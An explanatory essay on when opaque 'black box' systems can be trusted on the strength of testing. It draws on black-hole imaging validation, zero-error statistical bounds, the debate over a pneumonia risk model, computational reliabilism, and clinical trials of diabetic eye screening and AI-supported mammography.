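# When a black box can be trusted because it can be tested

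## What a black box is and what testing one means

A black box is a system whose users can observe the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it works. The name spread from American radar research in the Second World War, when engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology housed amplifiers and filters in black-speckled cases. Users needed to know little more than what signal went in and what came out. People now apply the term to medicines, to human experts and above all to machine-learning software, which adjusts its own settings to fit many examples.

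Many such systems are good enough to be useful, which raises the question of whether people may act on the output of a system they cannot understand if its record is good. A common answer is that they may, provided someone has checked enough of its outputs against the right answers to know how often it errs. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) defends a version of this answer for astronomy, noting that scientists have long trusted instruments such as microscopes without first understanding how they work. Critics reply that nobody can be sure a model is right without knowing why it gives the answers it gives. Much depends on what counts as a good record and whether anyone can collect one.

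### Three sources of opacity

Opacity, the property of being a black box, can have different causes. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, looked at systems that sort people and messages, such as spam filters and credit scores, and identified three. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. A lender may refuse to publish its credit score formula even if the formula would fit on a page. The second is the reader's lack of skill. If a company publishes the code of its spam filter, programmers can read it, but most of the people whose mail it sorts cannot. The third is complexity. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current machine learning, turns an input into an output through millions or billions of small arithmetical steps, and even an expert who had every number could not follow them in any reasonable time.

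A court can order a company to hand over its formula, and a hired programmer can explain code to a layman. Neither remedy helps much when a system is hard to understand because it is complex, so the case for relying on tests matters most for such systems.

Complexity can also make a model opaque to the people who wrote its equations. Astronomers simulate the hot gas around Sagittarius A\*, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, from physics they chose themselves. The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration, which links radio telescopes around the world, compared these simulations with eleven observed properties of the source. Six of the more experimental simulations passed at first, but Doboszewski and Elder recount that each failed at least one comparison when the astronomers ran it for longer. The comparisons exposed the failures despite the simulations' opacity, but the collaboration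 could not tell whether the fault lay in the physics, one of the measurements or the numerical methods, so it had no way to correct it.

### Opacity and testability

A system is testable in a given use when people can compare its outputs with known outcomes often enough, and in realistic enough conditions, to estimate its error rate. A known outcome is the right answer for a case, established independently of the system. This definition does not refer to how the system works. Some black boxes are testable and some are not, and the same is true of systems whose workings people understand.

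| | Testable | Not testable |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent** | A spring balance: anyone can see the spring stretch, and standard weights check the reading | A safety model for buried nuclear waste: experts can read its equations, but the outcome lies thousands of years away |
| **Opaque** | Aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked | A secret formula for rating schoolteachers, which the teachers had no means of checking |

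The waste model shows that transparency alone does not make a system testable. A government that wants to bury radioactive waste has to know how groundwater will carry it through the rock, and hydrologists predict this with a model made of explicit equations. *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) examines such models, including those for a planned repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The planners proposed to validate their models against field tests, laboratory tests and natural sites that resemble the repository.

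Oreskes and colleagues objected that a model's match with today's measurements does little to guarantee its accuracy over the period that matters. An error in the input data may be too small to notice over the years with measurements but grow large over a much longer span. The site itself may change in ways nobody foresaw. Two wrong assumptions may also cancel each other, so that a faulty model fits the data, often without anyone being able to tell. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, a regulator judging whether a waste site will meet certain long-term standards looks for "a reasonable expectation" that it will, because proof in the ordinary sense is unavailable.

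Oreskes and colleagues extend their conclusion beyond waste sites to all models of natural systems. They hold that nobody can verify such a model, because observations that agree with it only make it more probable, and some other model could always have produced the same agreement. They suspected that the same holds for many models in artificial intelligence. Testing a black box is still useful because the tester claims only that the box errs at about a certain rate on cases like those in the test, not that its inside works the way the world does. A long series of comparable cases can support that claim. The waste model has no such series, since there is one repository and one outcome, which will arrive too late to help. The point about cancelling errors still applies to black boxes, because a system that gives right answers for bad reasons may stop giving them when conditions change.

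### How an outcome becomes known

The simplest way to learn the right answer is to wait for it. A lender, for example, finds out in a few years whether a borrower repaid. Waiting takes little effort and the result is hard to dispute, but it can be slow, and the lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

When waiting would not help, experts can supply the answer. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroids in the archive of the Hubble Space Telescope, where an asteroid that drifts across the view leaves a faint trail. Over about a year, 11,482 volunteers marked 1,488 trails in the images, and astronomers used these labels to train a neural network. The network then found 2,487 new candidates in the full archive. The astronomers could check these without knowing how the network recognised a trail, and they confirmed 1,701, of which 670 matched objects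 already on record.

The check still has gaps. About a third of the candidates were not confirmed, which gives a rough idea of how many were false alarms. But astronomers can't find misses by reviewing candidates, because they never see the trails that the network overlooked. To count those, someone has to search a sample of the images that the network passed over. The experts can also be wrong, so their labels are not always known outcomes.

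When no one has seen the answer or ever will, testers can build a case whose answer they know because they made it. The Event Horizon Telescope's picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 depended on such tests. In April 2017, seven stations at five sites observed the galaxy's centre, and each pair supplied a small part of the information needed for a full picture. Very different pictures fit such sparse data, so imaging software must fill the gaps with assumptions, for instance that the image is fairly smooth and that brightness is never negative. A bad assumption could add a feature that is not in the sky.

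*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration, 2019) describes two precautions. The collaboration first split its imaging specialists into four teams, which worked for seven weeks without discussing their results. All four teams produced images of a ring about 40 microarcseconds across and brighter in the south. (A microarcsecond is a millionth of an arcsecond, which is 1/3600 of a degree.) Their agreement made it less likely that the specialists had influenced one another into finding a ring, but it could not rule out a flaw common to all their methods.

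The collaboration therefore tested the software on four artificial sources: a ring, a crescent, a filled disk and a pair of separate blobs. For each shape, it calculated what the telescopes would have recorded and added noise and calibration faults like those of the real instruments. It then ran three software packages on this simulated data with thousands of different settings and compared each resulting picture with the original shape. A combination of settings passed if it fitted the real M87 data and reproduced the four shapes, on average, to within the resolution of the telescope. In one package, 1,572 of 37,500 combinations passed, and in another, 529 of 10,800 did.

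Software tuned on rings might draw rings everywhere, so the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration repeated the tuning with one shape left out. When that shape was the disk, all three packages still drew a disk from the disk's data. This is good evidence that the ring in M87 did not come from the tuning. It is weaker evidence that the packages can correctly draw sources unlike any of the four shapes, and none of the four reproduced every feature of the real M87 data.

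Simulated cases can also expose weaknesses that would go unnoticed with real data. For Sagittarius A\*, the collaboration tested its software on simulated sources known to be rings. *First Sagittarius A\* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that the methods usually recovered the ring but sometimes produced images without one that still fitted the data well. An astronomer with only the real recordings could not have known that such an image was wrong.

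The same program can be testable in one use but not in another. A later machine-learning method called PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes and produced a version of the M87 picture about twice as sharp as the original. Doboszewski and Elder would trust opaque methods where astronomers can check them against established results. Where there are none, they ask that an opaque method agree with other methods that do not share its assumptions. Astronomers can blur PRIMO's picture to the telescope's resolution and compare it with the earlier images. They have nothing independent to compare the finer detail with, and Doboszewski and Elder advise against relying on it.

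### What an error-free test shows

Even if a system gets every known outcome right, its error rate may still be well above zero, and a short calculation shows how high it could be.

Call the error rate *p*. The system gets a single case right with probability 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, it gets *n* of them right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The tester then looks for the largest *p* at which a perfect run would still have one chance in twenty, the usual convention:

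(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. Hence

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A run of 300 cases without an error therefore supports an error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The approximation is good for more than about 30 cases and tolerable for fewer. For 20 cases, it gives 15% instead of the exact 14%.

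Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The second figure corresponds to a series of about 25 patients. They argued that it was premature to call an operation the method of choice on such evidence.

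The bound is an upper limit, and the true error rate may be anywhere below it. A system that errs once in 200 cases has a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a mistake, so we can't use a perfect score on 300 cases to distinguish it from a system that errs once in 10,000. To support a claim that the rate is as low as one in 10,000, we need about 30,000 cases without an error. A single mistake in 300 cases raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

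False alarms and misses also need separate counts. If only 10 of the 300 people in a medical test have the disease, there are only 10 chances to miss it, so the true miss rate could still be about 26% even after a perfect score.

Some statisticians object to the rule itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a deliberately cautious bound can mislead when it is used in a further calculation, and that it is better to start from what is already known about the risk and update that estimate with the test. For example, suppose a hospital has records of two operations, and nothing has gone wrong in either. If it treats 3/*n* as the actual risk, the operation with the shorter record will look more dangerous. The objection is sound, but for a new and opaque system we may have little prior knowledge to start from, and the simple bound at least shows how much the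 test alone can support.

The calculation also rests on three assumptions, any of which can fail. It multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the cases are independent. If whatever causes the software's errors on a given night affects every image taken that night, 300 telescope images from 30 nights may behave more like 30 cases, and the ceiling is then nearer 10% than 1%.

The test cases must also be representative, meaning they resemble the cases the system will handle in use, in both kind and frequency. Doboszewski and Elder give an example from cosmology where they did not. Researchers trained a model on simulated galaxies, and it could estimate the density of matter in the whole simulated universe to within about 10% from the properties of a single galaxy. It could not do this for galaxies from a different simulation program, and a model trained on the second program failed on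 galaxies from the first. Further tests on the original simulation would not have revealed this, no matter how many were run.

Finally, the system must not change after the test. A software update openly breaks this assumption. Developers break it less visibly when they adjust the system in response to the test results and test it again on the same cases. Oreskes and colleagues found hydrologists doing this with groundwater models. The hydrologists would tune a model on half of their data and keep the other half to verify it. The model usually fitted the second half badly, so they tuned it again until it fitted, which left them no unused data to test it on.

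## Medicines and the case for trusting results over explanations

Doctors have long prescribed drugs without anyone being able to explain how they worked, because patients who took them got better. The most familiar argument for trusting a black box that can be tested comes from this practice. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made that argument in 2019 in reply to critics who wanted reasons for medical software's conclusions.

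### London's argument

The critics reasonably expected experts to be able to explain their judgments. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, because engineers know how steel behaves and can calculate the stresses with little error. Other people can then check the reasons and hold the engineer to account for a mistake. London accepts this picture of expertise for engineering but not for medicine, where knowledge of causes is much less complete.

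Drugs are his main evidence. Aspirin was used for nearly a century before anyone could explain how it worked, and doctors have used lithium to steady moods for half a century although how it works is still uncertain. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, collect further examples from other writers, including penicillin, paracetamol and electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression.

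Even when doctors have a theory, London argues, they often cannot depend on it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer in the hope of preventing it. Those who took the supplements developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the comparison group, so the researchers stopped the trial early.

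About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach the large final trials fail there. Most of these drugs had a plausible theory behind them, so a plausible theory is weak evidence that a treatment works.

A randomised trial can test a treatment without a theory of how it works. Researchers randomly assign patients to the treatment or a comparison group. With enough patients, the two groups will be similar in age, severity of illness and even factors that nobody recorded, so a clear difference in outcomes is very probably due to the treatment.

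London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, careful testing justifies trust better than explanation does. If an opaque program finds a disease more accurately than the alternatives, a hospital that rejects it for its opacity will leave some patients undiagnosed and send others for needless tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice", unless there is good reason to expect the simpler models to benefit patients in some other way.

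He attaches conditions to this conclusion. Regulators should limit each program to the tasks it has been validated for, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and look for circumstances in which it becomes less accurate. Before doctors rely on it, researchers should run prospective trials, which follow new patients forward in time, to compare it with existing care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should keep auditing it as their patients and practices change.

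The comparison with existing care has to be fair. *The AI/ML Wars* (Mayo, 2022) describes a machine that succeeds 90% of the time and a doctor who succeeds 80% of the time. The machine may have the higher rate only because the doctor treated the hardest patients.

Paracetamol is a better example than aspirin of a medicine trusted for its trial results. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, about half a century before randomised trials became usual, so for much of its history doctors relied on experience. Mayo quotes a *Lancet* article in which Ghassemi and colleagues point out that paracetamol's mechanism is still disputed, but that many randomised trials have shown it to be safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues want the same standard for medical software.

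Mayo also recalls a case in which a lack of testing, rather than opacity, caused the harm. Researchers at Duke University developed a model to choose chemotherapy for breast cancer patients, and doctors began using it before anyone had properly validated it. The researchers had left out data that did not fit. Mayo doubts that the model counted as a black box.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known objection to London's position comes from a project that began in the mid-1990s. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, describes how he and his colleagues trained several models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who would die. They hoped hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions on the test data.

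Another model was less accurate but produced rules that people could read. It learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team took this rule to the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals consider them high-risk and treat them aggressively, often in intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

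Some invented figures show why an ordinary test would miss the problem. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care, 10% of other patients die with ordinary care, and 20% of asthmatics would die if doctors sent them home. The records contain only the first two figures, so a model that puts an asthmatic's risk at 5% will do well on any new records from hospitals with the same policy. But if a hospital sends asthmatics home because the model rates them as low-risk, one in five of them will die. That outcome is missing from the records because doctors gave asthmatics intensive care instead of sending them home.

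Caruana and his colleagues were fairly sure that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and they decided not to use it on patients. Years later, researchers at Microsoft and Cornell applied an improved version of a readable method, the generalised additive model, to the same records. In its simplest form, such a model adds up a separate contribution from each factor:

score = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart disease) + …

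The computer learns each function *f* from the data, and a doctor can look at each one separately. A higher score means a higher risk. The new model was as accurate as the best neural networks the team trained on this data. In the new model, chest pain and heart disease also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma. The earlier rules had not revealed this, so correcting the neural network for asthma alone would have left other dangerous errors.

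Caruana concludes that high accuracy on test data is not enough and that people need to see what a model has learned. London argues instead that the model correctly predicted what its data allowed it to predict, which was who dies given the care that patients usually receive. The hospital wanted to know who would be safe without that care, and nobody had validated the model for that purpose. London adds that a readable model can also mislead, because people may assume that a factor that lowers the predicted risk is a cause of the lower risk.

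London is right about the nature of the fault, and Caruana largely agrees. He notes that an insurer setting aside money for future claims would want the model to count asthmatics as low risk, since they do die less often. Whether the model is correct therefore depends on its intended use.

Caruana has the stronger argument about how anyone would have found the fault. The team knew what the model was for and had a good test result, but they went to the doctors because they saw the odd rule. London suggests that with fuller treatment records, even a simple model would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. That would work only if some asthmatics in the records had not received intensive care. A prospective trial could also have exposed the fault, but patients in the trial might have died first.

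Inspection was cheaper and harmed nobody, but it worked because the rule was so strange that someone with no medical training could question it. People reading a model may miss a false pattern that sounds plausible, just as surgeons accepted the theory behind radical mastectomy. Inspection is therefore useful for finding faults before a trial, though it is a poor substitute for the trial itself.

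### Can testing be thorough enough?

The two sides met in *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), a panel at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, argued that testing is what matters in the end. He cited aspirin and the stages of drug trials, which researchers stop if too many patients die. Caruana answered with the pneumonia model and argued that people can find faults in testing only when they can interpret the results. LeCun granted that testers have to be careful, but he has kept to his view. Nabla's *AI in Healthcare* reports that he later told the cardiologist Eric Topol that "testing and clinical trials is really where the answer is".

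David Bau, a computer scientist who was about to write a dissertation on making neural networks understandable, gave two reasons for doubting this in *In Code We Trust?* (2017). First, a system that takes in just 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Second, a sample describes only the world it came from, and people keep changing the world, sometimes deliberately to beat the system.

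Random testing can give good evidence that errors are rare even when there are too many possible inputs to check them all. By the rule in the previous section, 3,000 randomly chosen cases without an error support an error rate below about 0.1%, whether there are a million possible inputs or 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Opinion polls work for the same reason. However, a random sample does not reveal which rare inputs will fail, which matters if an adversary is looking for them. It also gives no assurance once conditions change.

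Bau would therefore require code to follow rules that people can understand, so that they can anticipate what it will do in new situations. For example, a doctor who knows that a model treats asthma as protective can see that it will become dangerous if hospitals stop giving asthmatics extra care. But a rule drawn from old data goes out of date as easily as a neural network does, and someone still has to notice when that happens.

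Elizabeth Holm, a materials scientist, preferred to decide case by case. In 2019 she described three circumstances in which a black box is worth using: when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, as in targeted advertising; when the black box gives the best results available; and when its output gives people ideas to investigate. A model used to decide which pneumonia patients to send home clearly does not meet the first condition. It could meet the second, but only the kind of trial London asks for would show this. The third is easier to meet, because doctors can investigate a surprising pattern without basing treatment on it.

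### The opacity of human judgement

Patients already rely on doctors whose reasoning they cannot inspect. London points out that doctors often treat patients who differ from the people in the clinical trials, perhaps because they are older or have a second disease. The doctor uses judgement to adjust the treatment, and it may be unclear what information went into that judgement or whether an equally qualified colleague would have reached the same one.

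Asking the doctor does not fully solve the problem. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher John Zerilli and his co-authors, who note that people are often mistaken about their own motives and can invent reasons after the fact. The comparison between human and AI opacity also arises in a dispute about science. Inkeri Koskinen argues that scientists cannot take proper responsibility for the workings of opaque AI systems, and that this undermines the trust that research depends on. Peters replies in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024) that she overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are, and that trust does not require full transparency.

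The comparison shows that opacity alone is a poor reason to reject a program while accepting a doctor's word. Hatherley and colleagues concede that this is a strong argument against banning opaque systems, but add that hospitals may still have reason to prefer a system that people can interpret.

Programs are easier to test than doctors, because a researcher can run a program on 10,000 old cases in an afternoon and few doctors would agree to such a test. But a program installed in a thousand hospitals may make the same mistake in all of them, while doctors' mistakes vary from one doctor to the next. Doctors can also answer a patient's questions, even if imperfectly. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts that good results might justify an opaque system if results were all that mattered, but objects that opacity deprives patients of answers to key questions about their treatment.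 A duty to give reasons can therefore exist even when the error rate is low.

### Justified belief and justified action

London's argument leaves open how much evidence of reliability is enough. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, approach this question through computational reliabilism, a theory that Juan Durán and Nico Formanek first developed for computer simulations. It builds on an older philosophical idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On this view, people may trust their eyesight without knowing any optics.

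In its formal version, the argument is that the next results are more likely to be trustworthy if a reliable process produced the results so far than if an unreliable one produced them by luck. Suppose one program diagnoses a disease correctly in 95% of cases and another tosses a coin. Both might get five cases in a row right, since the coin has one chance in 32 of doing so. On the sixth case, the first program still has a 95% chance of being right, while the second has only 50%. Past success therefore justifies trusting the next result only if there is reason to think it was not luck.

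Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators that can supply such a reason:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the program's solutions with known solutions, and its output with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or comes from some arbitrary simplification in it.
- **A history of successful and failed use.** This covers the record of the methods that went into designing, coding and running the program.
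- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the program and decide whether to approve it.

In medicine they put most weight on expert knowledge, partly because the same program can be more reliable in one hospital than in another. They cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, whose reliability differed between a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen.

Of the four indicators, only validation directly compares a program's output with known outcomes. A program could have eminent supporters and a long history of use even if no one had measured its error rate. The theory is therefore less strict than London's conditions, and it does not rank the indicators.

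Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace these indicators. Developers often explain an opaque program with a second program, which may highlight the parts of a scan that seem to have mattered most. But users then need a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. Mayo quotes a similar warning from Babic and colleagues, who call such explanations "fool's gold" because they may not be the actual reasons for a prediction. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) is more favourable, arguing that the ethical problems of black boxes can be solved even while there is no technical way to see inside them. An explanation may then be useful even if it does not show how often the program errs.

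Even a well-justified belief does not settle what a doctor should do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups could accept the program's output and say they were putting safety first.

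A short calculation shows how they can disagree. Let *q* be the probability that the baby will develop the infection, *a* the harm of needless antibiotics and *b* the harm of delay if the infection is real. Treatment has an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*a*, and waiting has an expected harm of *qb*. Treatment is the better choice when

*q* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

A doctor who thinks delayed treatment is nine times as harmful as needless antibiotics will treat any baby with a risk above 10%, while one who thinks it is only twice as harmful will wait until the risk passes 33%. If the program correctly estimates a baby's risk at 20%, the first doctor will treat and the second will wait. More testing could show how often each harm occurs, but not how much weight to give it.

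Patients disagree about such weights too. One may want to live as long as possible, while another cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma therefore want programs to offer several suitable treatments instead of one, and doctors to discuss the risks and side effects of each with the patient.

### Objections to computational reliabilism

In a reply in the same journal, four Oxford philosophers (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*) argue that belief and action are harder to separate than Durán and Jongsma suppose. A program that recommends a course of chemotherapy may have a value judgement about pain or length of life built into it, and if the program is opaque, neither doctor nor patient can find out. Even a diagnosis can contain a judgement about what counts as a normal body. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on tests alone,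 because a test compares a program's output with a known outcome, and there is none for how much pain an extra month of life is worth.

They also worry that a reliable program can become unreliable. In their example, a factory poisons the people who live near it, and a program learns that unclear scans from that postal district usually mean severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the program may keep giving the same diagnosis, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have done harm.

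Such overtreatment is hard to see. Suppose surgeons remove 100 small tumours on a program's advice and every patient survives. The program appears to have been right each time, but the record would look the same if 30 of the tumours had been harmless. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials can reveal the problem. In a trial, researchers would use the program for one group of patients and not for another. If the first group had more operations but no fewer deaths, the extra surgery would have achieved nothing.

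Their last objection is to the comparison with drugs. Aspirin's mechanism stays the same, whereas many programs change as they take in new data. That mechanism is also a fact of nature, while people decide how a program works and could have built it differently. A doctor who prescribes lithium can look up who took part in the trials and judge whether the patient resembles them, but a doctor given a recommendation by an opaque program may not know which facts about the patient affected it.

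In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) said they had never meant their list of indicators to be complete. They were willing to add a measure of the uncertainty of each of a program's answers. They agreed that the proper role of such programs in treatment was still an open question. They wanted doctors to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are any good. They did not discuss the factory, overtreatment or the comparison with aspirin.

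London's conditions handle several of these points better than the four indicators do. Continued audits could detect the change after the factory closed, and a randomised prospective trial could reveal the overtreatment. Regulators could partly answer the aspirin objection by treating each major update as a new product that needs new evidence. Hidden value judgements remain a problem for both theories, because a program can pass every trial by a standard that a particular patient would reject.

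### The people who use the output

An accurate program helps a patient only if somebody responds to it well. Hatherley and colleagues use this point to turn London's charge of lethal prejudice against London's own position. If doctors distrust an opaque program and ignore it, its accuracy is wasted, and patients might do better with a less accurate program that doctors understand and use. They cite interviews in which some medical specialists wanted a program only to point out suspicious areas on an image for them to examine, and did not need it to be very accurate for that purpose. The argument is plausible, but trials would have to show whether a less accurate program leads to better care. The argument therefore supports London's demand that researchers measure what happens to patients as well as how often the program is right.

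Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, make a related criticism of computational reliabilism. The process that leads to a belief includes the person who reads the output, so the same program can be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. They imagine a rescue robot whose screen reads "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that a door is certainly ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Durán had moved some way towards this view in *Beyond transparency* (2025), which counts experts' skills and the research culture around a program as evidence of reliability, along with measurements of the program itself. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes another indicator, complementarity, meaning that a person and a program do better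 together than either does alone.

*Response* (2026), another recent critical commentary on Durán and Jongsma's theory, objects on statistical grounds. It argues that they confuse separate technical ideas and ignore methods that economists and medical statisticians already use to handle uncertainty and identify causes. It calls for rigorous validation, published performance measures and proper causal analysis. Durán and Jongsma already include validation among their indicators, but not causal analysis. The pneumonia model shows why they should, because however accurately it predicted deaths under existing care, the hospital could not have learned from it what would happen to asthmatics at home.

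Schmidt and Blatt also ask how reliable a process has to be before anyone should rely on it. Being right more often than wrong is the minimum, and they argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes, with separate limits for false alarms and misses. Few doctors or patients could check whether a program meets such a standard, so they have to depend on certification by people who can, as they already do with licensed drugs.

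## Diagnostic software and sepsis alarms in hospitals

A hospital that relies on certification needs to know what kind of test the certificate is based on. Developers can test medical software in four main ways, and each can expose errors that cheaper ones miss.

The cheapest way to test a diagnostic program is with a held-out sample. The developer sets aside some records, trains the program on the rest and then tests it on those set aside. A good result means the program has done more than memorise its training cases, but the test records still come from the same hospitals, with the same scanners and working habits. External validation uses existing records from places that played no part in building the program. Old records can't show whether a busy clinic assistant will take a usable picture. A prospective study can, because it follows new patients through the ordinary routine, but it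 usually measures only whether the program is right. To find out whether patients do better, researchers need a randomised trial that compares care with and without the program.

Randomised trials of AI in healthcare are scarce. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (2026), a systematic review, found 54 published between 2017 and 2025, the smallest with 20 participants. The US Food and Drug Administration lists more than 1,000 authorised devices that use AI.

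### A prospective trial of an eye test

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Doctors can treat the damage if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR lets an ordinary clinic do the first check. An assistant photographs both retinas, and the software determines whether the patient should see a specialist, without a doctor looking at the pictures.

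Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease at ten primary care sites for their *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Safeguards mattered because some of the researchers had ties to the manufacturer. They locked the software before the trial and discussed the targets with the FDA in advance. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, had to exceed 85%. Specificity, the share without it whom the system clears, had to exceed 82.5%. Clinic staff took the system's photographs after four hours of training. The diagnoses used to check the system came from a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which used expert photographers, pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina, and a separate scan for swelling.

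The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients. The system flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, missing 25, and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. About a quarter of its referrals were unnecessary. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, so the system met both targets. It caught all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could still be nearly one in five by the 3/*n* rule.

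Sensitivity exceeded the target only narrowly, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Another 40 patients had no completed expert grading. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, which was still high enough to rule out the level they had defined beforehand as unacceptable. The software could not read the photographs of a further 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease. Clinics need to refer such patients, because treating an unreadable photograph as a negative result would lower sensitivity to 83% (173 of 208 patients with the disease).

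A nearly identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset, so the miss rate rose from 3% in the laboratory to about 13% in the clinic. This was partly because the laboratory's experts had graded the same pictures the software analyzed, so signs of disease outside them could not count as misses. The clinic staff also took poorer photographs than professionals would have. Still, the software's 87% sensitivity in the clinic compares well with that of eye specialists examining patients directly, who caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases in three earlier studies, though those studies involved different patients.

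The FDA authorised the system in 2018, the first time it had allowed any AI to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. These limits are sensible, because the trial was not designed to test for other eye diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system flagged only five of them. A patient who skips a full eye examination because the system gave an all-clear could be worse off.

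### A randomised trial of breast screening

The eye trial measured detection but did not follow patients to see who kept their sight. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening came closer to measuring what happens to patients. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to two methods of reading mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the European standard. In the other group, a program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

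The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. They are a good measure because they reveal cancers that screening missed, which a review of flagged mammograms does not.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI method "non-inferior" if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the control group's, and the upper limit of 1.18 just met that condition.

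In the press, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) made the stronger claim that AI reduces these diagnoses by 12%. The counts were 82 with AI and 93 without it, a difference of 11 among more than 100,000 women. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41% of the time. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the AI method is better on this measure, though it is good evidence that the method is not much worse.

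The evidence for a benefit comes from the cancers found at screening. Radiologists using AI found 338 of the 420 cancers in their group (about 81%), while those in the control group found 262 of 355 (74%). False alarms were about equally common in both groups. In an earlier analysis of the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The benefit of the extra detection is harder to judge. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional tumours would probably not have been detected within two years without AI. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early is valuable, but others might never have harmed anyone, which is the overtreatment problem that Véliz and colleagues described. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is optimistic because most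 of the extra tumours were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds should help settle the question, because the control group's total should catch up if AI merely finds the same cancers sooner.

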